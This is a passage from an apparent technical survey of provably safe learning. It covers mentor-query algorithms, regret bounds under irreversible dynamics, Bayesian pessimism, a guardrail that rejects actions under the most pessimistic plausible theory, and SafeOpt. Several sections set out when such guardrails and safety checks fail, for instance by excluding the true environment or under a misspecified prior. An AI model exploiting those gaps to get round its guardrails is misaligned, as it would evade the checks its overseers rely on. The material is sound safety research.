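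$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T.$$

The expected number of queries grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. As $T$ grows, the regret and the share of rounds with a query both tend to zero, but very slowly in high dimensions. Here are the figures for a million rounds with $d = L = \sigma = 1$:

| Dimensions | Distance $\varepsilon$ | Share of rounds with a random query | Limit on expected mistakes | Limit on expected regret |
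|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10% | 1,392 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 25% | 250 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 53% | 61 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 72% | 35 | 9.3 |

The plain difference in survival cannot exceed 1, so under these settings the bound is informative only in one dimension. In ten dimensions, the learner makes few mistakes, but its nearest familiar input may be so far away that each mistake carries a 27% risk. Reducing the factor $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ to 0.01 takes a million rounds in one dimension and $10^{42}$ in ten.

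The learner queries the mentor about unfamiliar inputs in addition to making random queries. Some of these unfamiliar inputs can be within $\varepsilon$ of each other. For example, if the mentor says "stop" on one input and Hedge proposes "go" on a nearly identical input in the next round, the learner asks again because there is no stored "go" nearby. The proof counts such repeated queries as mistakes by Hedge, which it has already bounded. The remaining inputs with the same mentor action are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, which limits their number. In the one-dimensional example on $[0,1]$, the distance check adds at most about 21,000 expected queries to the 100,000 random ones.

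This theorem assumes no prior over environments. Its expected regret is an average over the learner's random choices and, when inputs are σ-smooth, over the inputs too. The learner never observes $\mu$, so for a given mentor policy it behaves the same way under every $\mu$. The bound therefore holds for every $\mu$ at once.

The learner also does not need to know $L$ or $\sigma$ to run the algorithm, but a person deciding whether to deploy it needs some idea of both. Without that, they can conclude from the theorem that the risk eventually vanishes, but not whether a million rounds are enough.

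### Thresholds against a hostile opponent

Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm for one-dimensional inputs that an opponent may choose freely. It assumes that the mentor's action changes only a limited number of times along the line, rather than assuming a finite VC or Littlestone dimension. For example, a threshold policy changes action at most once, so it has at most two segments, "go" and "stop".

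The learner divides the line into short buckets. It queries the first input in each bucket and reuses that answer for later inputs there. After a bucket receives a certain number of inputs, the learner splits it in half, and a half without a stored answer needs a new query.

Suppose there are a million rounds, and buckets start with a width of 0.0001 and split after 100 inputs. Copying can cause errors only in a bucket that contains the boundary. Before the first split, the opponent can cause up to 100 errors there, each with a loss of at most $0.0001L$, so they add up to at most $0.01L$. The next bucket around the boundary is half as wide, so another 100 errors add at most $0.005L$. The total loss stays below $0.02L$ however many times the buckets split. The paper's general theorem gives a looser limit of $0.04L$, and at most 50,000 queries if the inputs lie in $[0,1]$.

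This bound holds for every sequence of inputs and the learner makes no random choices, so the only average is over the noise that $\mu$ describes. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class with a finite VC dimension is manageable when an opponent fully controls the inputs.

### Removing local generalization

An appendix to the same paper contains the earlier interval problem, where "go" is right only inside one unknown interval. The problem has finite VC dimension and its uniform inputs are σ-smooth with $\sigma = 1$, so it meets every condition of the positive theorem except local generalization. Yet every learner that queries on a vanishing share of inputs fails on it in the worst case.

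The proof resembles the one for the sectioned example, where the learner lacks thousands of separate facts and each error does a little harm. In the interval problem, however, the learner lacks only the location of the special section, and one error is fatal.

The threshold problem also has only one unknown location, but each answer determines the action for a whole range of inputs. In the interval problem, a "stop" answer rules out only the intervals that contain the input asked about.

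Finding the interval is the hard part, because a learner that starts with one input known to be inside it only has to find two thresholds, one on each side of that input. The learner can then apply the bracket rule to each side without ever making a mistake, using at most $4(1+\ln T)$ expected queries on independent inputs, or about 59 for a million rounds.

The appendix theorem therefore shows that a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs are not enough in general. However, some classes do not need local generalization, such as thresholds on independent inputs.

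### Can a better encoding remove a cliff?

Risk can change sharply between inputs that seem similar. Plaut and colleagues reply that if the risk jumps between a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm one, a good encoding would place them far apart. They add that the learner does not need the encoding itself, only a way to find the distance to the nearest stored input.

A suitable encoding exists for every environment. It scales the original inputs so that they all lie close together, and adds one coordinate that is 0 where the mentor would choose the first action and 1 where the mentor would choose the second. Inputs with different mentor actions are then at least 1 apart, and copying the mentor's action from one to the other lowers the payoff by at most 1. Copying between inputs with the same mentor action does not lower it. Local generalization therefore holds with $L=1$, however many cliffs the environment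 has.

But computing distances in this encoding requires knowing what the mentor would do. A learner with access to these distances could tell whether two inputs call for the same action without asking the mentor about both. The distances would then give the learner the safety knowledge it was supposed to acquire.

An encoding fixed in advance must also work for the whole environment class. At the level crossing, any two different distances lie on opposite sides of some possible $\theta$. Copying across $\theta$ incurs a loss of 1, so the encoding must place every two different distances at least $1/L$ apart. Only finitely many points with this spacing fit in a bounded region. If inputs never repeat exactly and the learner copies only between encoded points much closer than $1/L$, it has to ask every time.

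The reply is more convincing when something besides the mentor's answers shows where the risk changes abruptly. A medical guideline might already set a different rule for spots above 3 mm, or a further measurement might explain why two spots of nearly the same size carry different risks. The designer can then include this information in the encoding.

Plaut and colleagues argue that recognising unfamiliar inputs is easier than constructing a full encoding. They suggest that existing methods for detecting unusual inputs might help, but it is an open question, they say, whether the distances these methods measure satisfy local generalization. The correct action can also change abruptly between two familiar inputs. A hospital may have thousands of scans on each side of a 3 mm threshold, so a detector of unusual scans would be unlikely to flag scans on either side.

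Noise can make $L$ finite, but $L$ may still be too large for a useful guarantee. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 smooths a cliff on $[0,1]$, the maximum slope is about 400. With $L=400$, the one-dimensional bound in the table rises from 0.14 to about 56, which gives no information about the risk.

### Counting errors and abstentions separately

If similarity does not limit the harm from a mistake, a learner may have to avoid mistakes altogether. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced a framework for this in 2008 called "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, but its other answers must be accurate. In 2010, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum studied the trade-off between mistakes and "I don't know" answers by allowing a fixed number of mistakes and limiting how often the learner could say "I don't know".

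In the earlier example with 1,000 possible thresholds, the learner could make up to nine mistakes with no queries, or up to 999 queries with no mistakes. If it is allowed one mistake, it needs at most 43 queries, provided that it finds out when it has made the mistake.

The learner counts how many of the remaining rules disagree with the majority. Suppose it has $j$ queries left. If at most $j+1$ rules disagree, it follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, at most $j+1$ rules remain, and $j$ queries are enough to finish without another mistake. If more than $j+1$ rules disagree, the learner uses a query, and the answer eliminates at least $j+2$ rules. With 43 queries, this strategy can handle up to 1,035 rules.

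The limit of 43 holds for any 1,000 rules and any sequence of inputs, not just on average. It is useful if the first mistake is survivable. At the level crossing, where every wrong action is fatal, the learner may still need all 999 queries.

Other models combine errors and requests for help in one score. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2026) studies a learner that labels independent inputs from an unknown distribution. For each input, the learner can guess, without receiving feedback, or call an expert, which counts against its score. The aim is to minimise regret relative to an oracle. A single score suits errors that can be traded off against calls to the expert. It can be misleading for catastrophes, because saving enough calls could appear to compensate for a fatal guess.

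### Irreversible dynamics

In a talk on their original paper, Plaut and colleagues listed three directions for future work: earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe, learning without a mentor, and applying the ideas to reinforcement learning and large language models. Later papers address the first two.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* addresses the first with Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, including traps that the learner can never leave, and never reset the learner.

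Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start in the same state. Sublinear regret is an adequate goal here because the mentor and the learner follow separate paths. Suppose the mentor earns 1 per round, the learner earns 0 per round in a trap, and the learner has a 5% chance of entering the trap at the start. Even if the learner otherwise matches the mentor, its regret over $T$ rounds is about $0.05T$, which is linear in $T$.

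The proof has three steps. The first converts a learner that sees the right answer in every round into one that sees it only after a query. The second adds requests for help in unfamiliar states. The harm is again at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes, so the construction has to balance the distance $\varepsilon$ against the number of queries. In the third step, Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns high reward in these decision processes.

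The third step may seem surprising, since an agent can often stay safe by doing nothing useful. Plaut and colleagues note that avoiding catastrophe in a particular decision process does not generally imply high reward in it. But the guarantee must cover every $\mu$ that satisfies local generalization. Since the learner sees only the mentor's answers, $\mu$ can also stand for other quantities that change gradually when the learner copies those answers, such as the chance of reaching a rewarding state.

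The regret grows with an exponent of $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks with the factor

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

For a million rounds, this factor is about 0.03 in one dimension and 0.53 in ten, ignoring constants and other terms. Reaching 0.03 in ten dimensions would take about $10^{33}$ rounds.

Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for problems with infinitely many states in which every error is recoverable. The slow rate therefore does not seem to be specific to problems with irreversible errors. A learner could eventually ask about every state if there were finitely many, but with infinitely many it has to generalize from nearby examples, which become scarcer as the number of dimensions grows.

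This guarantee holds for every decision process that meets the assumptions. For each process, it holds on average over the random transitions between states and the learner's random choices.

### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut pursue the second direction. In their model, the learner either abstains or follows an existing policy. They place the familiar input, where acting has a positive reward, at the origin.

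The first impossibility theorem is about learners that begin by exploring. Suppose an input is more than $z$ from the origin with probability $1/z$ for every $z \ge 1$. The average distance is then infinite, because the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on each add about 2.3 to it. If the reward for acting is $1-L\|x\|$, a learner that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret.

The loss in any single run is finite, but its average over the inputs is infinite. The theorem applies to every input distribution with an infinite average distance. Standard bandit algorithms that start by trying every action once therefore fail. Liaw and Plaut say that a simple change extends the proof to learners that first abstain for a fixed number of rounds, or that make their first attempt with a constant probability.

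The second impossibility theorem uses the version of Heaven or Hell in which every input is at distance $T$. In the proof, a fair coin decides whether the reward for acting is 1 or $1-LT$, and the learner has no information about the coin until it acts. Its regret, averaged over the coin flip, is at least $(LT-1)/2$ if it ever acts and at least $T/2$ if it never does. Both bounds grow linearly in $T$.

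Liaw and Plaut prove that sublinear regret is possible when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Their learner sets a trusted region around the origin, with a radius that grows with $T$. It abstains outside this region and acts inside it unless the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. An action at distance $R$ from the origin loses less than $LR$, so the radius limits the harm from any one action.

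A growing region eventually contains almost all inputs from a fixed distribution. In the $1/z$ example, a radius of 1,000 leaves out one input in 1,000. Abstaining on such an input loses at most 1 in reward, so the expected loss over a million rounds is at most 1,000. The learner also loses some reward while it finds out where acting is harmful inside the region. The regret bound worsens as far-away inputs become more common, and it depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

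The guarantee holds for any reward function that satisfies the assumptions, but only on average over the inputs, the noise in the observed rewards and the learner's random choices. It also has no single rate for all input distributions, because by the second impossibility theorem, for any horizon $T$ there is a distribution under which the worst-case regret is proportional to $T$.

Sublinear regret also allows the learner to take harmful actions inside the trusted region while it gathers evidence. This is acceptable if later rewards can make up for the losses, as they can when the losses are financial. If any harmful action could end the run, the learner would need a guarantee that the total risk of such actions tends to zero. Sublinear regret does not provide that guarantee.

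## Guarantees for learners that reason from a prior

The learners of Plaut and colleagues start with no prior over environments. Bayesian learners start with a prior, update it on the evidence and use the posterior to choose their actions. Even so, their safety guarantees need not be prior-averaged.

### An average over possible terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, study a robot that explores unknown ground and must be able to get home when a recall signal comes. With $w$ as the robot's current belief, a plan is safe enough if

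$$\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,\Pr_\mu(\text{the robot gets home after the recall}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

They call the right-hand side the safety level. The sum is an average over environments, so this is a prior-averaged guarantee.

In one of their grid worlds, every square has a height from 1 to 5, and the robot considers all five equally likely. It can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. If it steps east, it can get back for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the step meets a safety level of 0.8. That figure averages over the five heights, and on the actual terrain the robot's chance of getting home is either 1 or 0.

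A planner must calculate the chance of getting home over the whole journey in each environment, then average those chances. Suppose a robot can get home only through a door that always opens in one environment and never opens in another, and the two environments are equally likely. The averaged chance of getting home is 50%. If the planner instead averages the two models first, it treats its uncertainty about the environment as randomness in each attempt, and plans for a door that opens half the time. In this averaged model, the robot is certain to get home because it can keep trying until the door opens.

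Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their algorithm therefore uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. In the door example, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt, which lowers the calculated chance of return from 1 to 0. The true average is 0.5, so the algorithm errs on the safe side by underestimating the chance of return.

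Tests of the method on a simulated square-kilometre-scale map of Mars scored each rover on how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain. A rover using the method scored 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. A rover without a safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. A rover that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98.

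The algorithm replans after every step and treats the robot's current position as the new home. Each plan brings a new allowance of risk, so a level of 0.98 doesn't limit the averaged risk of the whole run to 2%. The level also gives no protection on terrain to which the belief assigns zero probability. The method needs no Lipschitz constant and allows terrain with cliffs, because the belief can link the heights of different places and let the robot learn about ground before driving on it.

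### From an average to every hypothesis

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) starts from an average over hypotheses and derives a bound for every environment in a finite set. The learner has $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each specifying how the environment responds to actions and how an advisor, who serves as the mentor, behaves. The advisor never takes an action that permanently lowers the reward the learner can earn, and in each state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some $\epsilon$.

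The learner draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers possible. If so, the learner takes the action, which must be safe because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act instead. The learner also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, so that very unlikely hypotheses do not keep preventing it from acting.

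Kosoy measures regret in reward, relative to the best policy for the environment, and scales it to lie between 0 and 1. A reward $n$ rounds in the future counts for $\gamma^n$ of its value, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of rounds that matter. The main theorem bounds the average regret over the $N$ hypotheses. Dividing this bound by the prior weight $1/N$ gives a bound for each hypothesis. With suitable settings, every hypothesis then has regret of at most order

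$$N^{3/2}\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

leaving out a logarithm and factors for the advisor, the number of actions and the cost of recoverable errors. This is a worst-case guarantee over the $N$ hypotheses, but it can require very long runs. With ten hypotheses, the expression falls below 1 only when the horizon exceeds a million rounds. With 1,000 hypotheses, the horizon must exceed $10^{18}$.

The learner needs few calls to the advisor because each call provides information about which hypothesis is true. The initial uncertainty is only $\ln N$, about 6.9 for 1,000 hypotheses, and each call reduces it by some minimum amount on average. The number of calls grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many calls.

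If the true environment is not among the $N$ hypotheses, the safety check can fail. The advisor might take an action under every hypothesis but never in reality. The evidence may also rule out every hypothesis, in which case Kosoy allows the algorithm to do anything. The theorem does not assume that similar states call for similar actions. It does assume finitely many states, and Plaut and colleagues note that this assumption also avoids the exponential dependence on dimension in their bound.

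### Why the true environment rarely loses its weight

Dropping unlikely hypotheses is safe only if the true hypothesis is unlikely to be dropped. A short argument bounds the probability of dropping it in each environment separately.

Let $w_t$ be the posterior weight of the true environment $\mu$ after $t$ observations, so that $w_0 = w(\mu)$. Let $P_\mu(z)$ be the probability of the next observation $z$ in $\mu$, given the past and the learner's latest action. The learner's own forecast $M(z)$ is the average of this probability over all environments, weighted by the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $\mu$ by $P_\mu(z)/M(z)$, so

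$$\frac{1}{w_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{w_t}\cdot\frac{M(z)}{P_\mu(z)}.$$

The observation really comes from $\mu$, so we average over $z$ with the probabilities $P_\mu(z)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right] = \frac{1}{w_t}\sum_{z:\,P_\mu(z)>0} P_\mu(z)\,\frac{M(z)}{P_\mu(z)} = \frac{1}{w_t}\sum_{z:\,P_\mu(z)>0} M(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_t}.$$

The true probabilities cancel, and the remaining forecast probabilities add up to at most 1. The reciprocal of the true environment's weight therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

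The agent with the key and the hammer illustrates this. It gave the normal world a weight of 0.9, whose reciprocal is 1.111. If the world is in fact normal, the key works with probability 0.8, in which case the weight rises to 1 and the reciprocal falls to 1. The key fails with probability 0.2, in which case the weight falls to 0.643 and the reciprocal rises to 1.556. The average reciprocal is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1.556 = 1.111$, exactly the starting value.

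A non-negative supermartingale is unlikely ever to grow by a large factor. Suppose that it has probability $q$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value, and stop the process when it does. The average is then at least $q/\delta$ times the starting value. But the average cannot exceed the starting value, so $q \le \delta$. This is Ville's inequality, and for the posterior weight it gives

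$$\Pr_\mu\big(w_t \ge \delta\,w(\mu)\ \text{for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the reciprocal to a share price. If holding the share makes no profit on average, its price has at most a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold.

The probability in this inequality is for one fixed environment, so it averages over noise and the learner's randomness but not over the prior. The inequality holds however the learner chooses its actions. In Kosoy's algorithm, the true hypothesis starts with weight $1/N$, so the probability that its weight ever falls below $\eta$ is at most $\eta N$. Dropping other hypotheses only raises its weight.

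Bengio and colleagues show that the inequality is nearly exact when the true environment starts with a low weight. Suppose one possible first observation has a probability of 1% in the true environment and 100% in the only alternative, and the two environments give identical predictions afterwards. There is then a 1% chance that the true environment loses almost 99% of its weight on the first observation and never regains it.

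### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use this inequality to prove the safety of a pessimistic learner. The learner has a countable list of possible environments, which may be infinite, and gives each a positive prior weight. An environment's next response may depend on everything that has happened so far. In each round, the learner does the following:

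1. It ranks the environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds $\beta$.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these environments.
3. It draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates what that mentor would earn there. If this exceeds the reward from step 2 by more than a random margin, or if the reward from step 2 is zero, the learner asks the mentor.

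The control panel with 1,000 switches shows why $\beta$ must be high. Suppose the reward after the fatal switch is always zero. With $\beta = 0.99$, the learner keeps 991 environments and leaves out nine. It can then press a switch that is fatal only in one of those nine, because that switch is harmless in every environment it kept. In the worst case, it is no safer than the learner that always presses switch 1. With $\beta = 0.999$, it has to keep all 1,000 environments. Every switch is fatal in one of them, so the learner asks the mentor.

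The main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened before, such as taking a particular dangerous action in a particular situation. The proof imagines a copy $\mu_E$ of the true environment that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The rewards in the true environment never fall below some positive minimum. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

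the learner is never the first to cause $E$, though the mentor might be. Cohen and Hutter write the denominator as $c_E\,w(\mu)$, where $c_E$ is the copy's prior weight divided by the original's.

In the proof, the copy and the original make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$ until then. By the supermartingale argument, the copy's weight therefore stays above $1-\beta$ for the whole run, except with probability $(1-\beta)/w(\mu_E)$. The environments the learner leaves out have a total weight below $1-\beta$, so it must keep the copy. Since causing $E$ earns nothing in the copy, the learner either finds a better action or asks the mentor.

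For example, suppose the true environment has a weight of 0.1 and its copy has a weight of 0.001. With $\beta = 0.99999$, the bound on the probability of failure is 0.01. With $\beta = 0.99$, the bound is 10, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 1.

The theorem gives a prior-weighted guarantee that uses the weight of the copy instead of the original's. It holds for every true environment on the list and every event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, so it is not an average over the prior. It also does not give a single worst-case bound for the whole list, because the weights on an infinite list must approach zero. Moving $\beta$ towards 1 drives the bound to zero in each environment, but for any $\beta$ below 1 the bound still exceeds 1 in some environments on the list.

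The main attraction of the result is that the designers do not have to know or describe $E$, since nobody can list every possible catastrophe in advance. However, $E$ must depend only on the past and the action, not on how the action turns out. To cover actions that might cause an explosion, we can let $E$ be the event that the explosion risks of all actions so far, including the next one, add up to more than 1%. The theorem then applies if a program within the limits can calculate those risks.

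The exception for the mentor also matters because a mentor who would never cause a catastrophe alone might cause one from a situation that the learner has created. In a similar example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only a half. The learner comes to favour heads. However high $\beta$ is, an observer will eventually be 99% sure that the choices are not fair coin flips. The observer would be unlikely to become this sure if the mentor made every choice. If the theorem covers this event and $\beta$ is high enough, the mentor will probably make the choice that finally convinces the observer, after the learner has brought the observer close to 99% certainty.

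Cohen and Hutter also prove that the learner eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would and that its chance of asking tends to zero, but they give no rate for either. The comparison with the mentor starts from the situation the learner has reached, as in Lattimore and Hutter's definition of optimality.

To improve the bound, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first. The learner can then start from the resulting posterior, which may give the true environment much more weight. But the copy's weight grows only by the same factor. If the copy starts with a hundredth of the original's weight, its weight cannot exceed 0.01 before $E$ happens, so the bound cannot fall below $100(1-\beta)$.

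### A guardrail that uses the most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues apply the same inequality to a guardrail, a check that rejects an action if its estimated chance of harm is too high. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' estimates can obscure the correct one when most members disagree with it. The highest estimate is always at least the true risk, but it may come from a very implausible theory.

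Their solution is to take the highest estimate among the plausible theories. Rank the theories by posterior weight. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < \delta\,w(\mu)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{harm}_\mu(x) \;\le\; \max_{\nu\ \text{plausible}} \text{harm}_\nu(x)$$

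in every round and for every situation and proposed action $x$.

For a fixed $\alpha$, this covers every true theory with a prior weight above $\alpha/\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, those are the theories with more than 1% of the prior, of which there can be at most 99. The guarantee is worst-case at level $\delta$ within that group. Below the threshold, it weakens as the prior weight falls.

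The theorem bounds the chance of harm from each action, so the total risk depends on how many actions the guardrail accepts. If the guardrail rejects every action whose estimated chance of harm is above $C$, the chance of harm in $T$ rounds is at most $\delta + TC$.

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guarantee does not need $\alpha$ or $\delta$. From some round onwards, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and estimated harm never underestimates the true harm. But nobody knows which round that is, and the learner may cause a catastrophe before then.

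The experiments tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a single payout is too high. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average payouts, and the learner's prior gives all 1,024 possible strings equal probability. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the machine seldom exploded but the learner earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the posterior average. For $\delta = 5\%$, the theorem requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, where the guardrail is very cautious.

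For each of 10,000 episodes, the simulation draws a new string from the learner's prior. The death rates therefore estimate the average risk under a correct prior, not the risk with the worst string. Overall averages can also hide errors on dangerous actions. With a large $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated the harm of most actions but usually underestimated the harm of those whose true risk was 50%.

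### A prior weight of one in a million

A computer at a waterworks can open a valve. In the true environment, this would destroy the plant, but the prior gives that environment a weight of only one in a million. In every other environment, opening the valve is harmless and useful. All the environments predict the same gauge readings while the valve stays shut.

A learner that averages over its posterior estimates the risk at 0.0001% and opens the valve, though the actual risk is 100%. More readings would not have helped, because they cannot change the posterior weights.

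If $\alpha$ is below one in a million, the true environment counts as plausible, so the highest estimate of harm is 1 and the guardrail stops the learner. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the guardrail excludes the true environment and allows the action.

An even lower $\alpha$ protects against misleading evidence. Suppose that a certain gauge reading has a 1% chance in the true environment and is certain in the others. If it appears, the true environment's weight falls to about one in a hundred million. The settings required by the four results reflect this possibility or the division by prior weight:

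| Result | What it takes to guarantee a failure probability or regret of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel, for one plan | A safety level of 0.99999999 |
| Kosoy, with a million equal hypotheses | A horizon of about $10^{44}$ rounds, ignoring other factors |
| Cohen and Hutter, with a copy a thousandth as likely as the original | $1-\beta$ of at most $10^{-11}$ |
| Bengio and colleagues | $\alpha$ below $10^{-8}$ |

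Evidence can quickly raise the true environment's weight, even from a tiny starting value. If each reading were twice as likely in the true environment as in the rest, 20 readings would multiply its odds by about a million, raising a weight of about one in a million to about a half. The learner could collect these readings without touching the valve.

Without such evidence, a setting that protects against the valve can make the learner useless. Suppose the prior also contains a few thousand other environments of the same weight, each with a different fatal routine action. A guardrail that counts the true environment as plausible must count these too, so it rejects every routine action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

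### When the prior leaves out the true environment

If the true environment has zero prior weight, its posterior weight stays at zero whatever the evidence. The reciprocal in the supermartingale argument is then infinite from the start, and the bounds that divide by prior weight are meaningless.

Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to show that the posterior may never settle in this case. Suppose the risk of an irreversible action equals a fair coin's chance of landing tails, so the true risk is 50%. The learner considers only two theories, equally likely at first, in which the chance of tails is 10% or 90%. Each head multiplies the odds of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After four more heads than tails, the odds are 6,561 to 1 in favor of the first theory. A guardrail with $\alpha = 0.001$ then excludes the 90% theory and estimates the risk at 10%.

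A fair coin is certain to reach such a lead again and again. Tails will also repeatedly take the lead, making the learner just as confident that the risk is 90%.

A good approximation to the true environment can preserve part of the guarantee. If the list contains a model under which the probability of every event during the run, including catastrophe, is within $d$ of its true value, then the learner's true risk exceeds its risk under that model by at most $d$. But small errors accumulate, so if the model's predictions are off by 0.0001 in each round, $d$ can reach 0.63 over 10,000 rounds.

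A good fit to the data is not enough either. The harmless models at the waterworks predict every reading perfectly until the valve opens, so if the true environment were missing from the prior, nothing in the data would show the problem until it was too late.

Cohen and Hutter try to avoid this by making the list as large as possible. It can include every environment that a computer program can simulate, which they consider broad enough to make the assumption harmless. But a longer list leaves less weight for each environment, and no real computer could come close to calculating the posterior over such a list.

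### Why these results need no smoothness

None of the four results assumes that similar inputs call for similar actions. This may seem to conflict with the impossibility theorem for the interval problem, where every learner with a vanishing share of queries fails in the worst case.

The two results differ in whether the number of rounds or the environment is fixed first. The impossibility proof fixes the number of rounds and then chooses an interval that is hard to find in that time, so a longer run gets a narrower interval. Cohen and Hutter fix the environment and then let the run continue forever. On a countable list of intervals, each interval has positive weight, and a $\beta$ close enough to 1 makes the learner probably safe on that interval. The learner's chance of asking tends to zero, but this may take longer than any given horizon.

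In the earlier example with 10,000 equally likely sections, a learner that always keeps the true section plausible must treat every section as plausible until it rules that section out. It therefore has to ask once in almost every section, which takes about 10,000 queries. A prior over the sections would not help if the learner could make only 100 queries.

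## Safe exploration with Gaussian processes under both kinds of assumption

The learners in the last section had a prior over a list of environments. Engineers who tune robots and medical devices often use a Gaussian process, which is a prior over whole curves. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm that uses Gaussian processes, has both a prior-averaged and a worst-case guarantee. The calculations behind the two guarantees are almost the same, but they require different assumptions about the curve and different amounts of caution.

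Suppose an engineer is tuning a drone using a single setting $x$, between 0 and 1, that controls how sharply it turns. After each test flight, the engineer measures the drone's smallest distance to a wall and subtracts the half metre its rotors need. The result is $g(x)$, where $g$ is the safety function. A flight is safe if $g(x) \ge 0$, and any other flight destroys the engineer's only drone. The unknown function $g$ is the environment.

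Unlike the learner in Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner here observes how close it came to a catastrophe, which can remove the problem of the cliff. The outcome of a flight still jumps from safe to fatal where $g$ crosses zero, but the distance to the wall may shrink gradually and so warn the learner.

### From measurements to a band

A Gaussian process treats the value of $g$ at each setting as a random variable, and assumes that any finite group of these values has a joint normal distribution. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

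$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the length scale. Values at settings much closer than $\ell$ are nearly equal, and values at settings much further apart are nearly independent.

Let $\ell = 0.2$, and let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre at every setting. Under this prior, each setting is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The engineer already knows that 0.5 is safe, flies the drone there and measures $g(0.5) = 1.5$ with no error. With $\rho = k(x, 0.5)$, the posterior at $x$ has mean $1.5\rho$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At 0.6, the mean is 1.32 and the standard deviation is 0.47. At 0.8, they are 0.49 and 0.95, not far from the prior values of 0 and 1.

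Several noisy measurements require matrix versions of these formulas, but the result has the same form. After $t-1$ flights, the learner has a posterior mean $m_t(x)$ and a posterior standard deviation $s_t(x)$ for each setting. It then draws a band

$$m_t(x) \pm c_t\,s_t(x).$$

The two guarantees differ in the width factor $c_t$.

### How SafeOpt expands its safe set

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced SafeOpt in 2015. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several safety functions at once. The algorithm looks for the setting with the best performance, starting from at least one setting that it knows to be safe. Each round has four steps:

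1. It updates the band with the latest measurement.
2. It adds a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if, for some safe setting $x$, the bottom of the band at $x$ minus $L\,|x-x'|$ is at least zero. Here $L$ is a known Lipschitz constant of $g$.
3. Within the safe set, it finds the settings that might perform best and those that might allow the safe set to grow if a measurement there turned out well.
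4. Among these, it tests the setting with the widest band.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also give a simpler version without $L$, which counts a setting as safe if the whole band there is at or above zero. With a width factor of 2, the settings from 0.37 to 0.63 count as safe after the drone's first flight. A factor of 4.9 narrows the range to 0.44–0.56, and a factor of 10 narrows it to 0.47–0.53.

If $g$ stays inside the band at every setting in every round, the learner never tests an unsafe setting, because $g(x)$ is at least the bottom of the band. The safety theorem therefore only has to bound the probability that $g$ ever leaves the band.

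### A norm that measures roughness

The worst-case guarantee needs a limit on how rough $g$ can be. Every kernel has a matching set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points,

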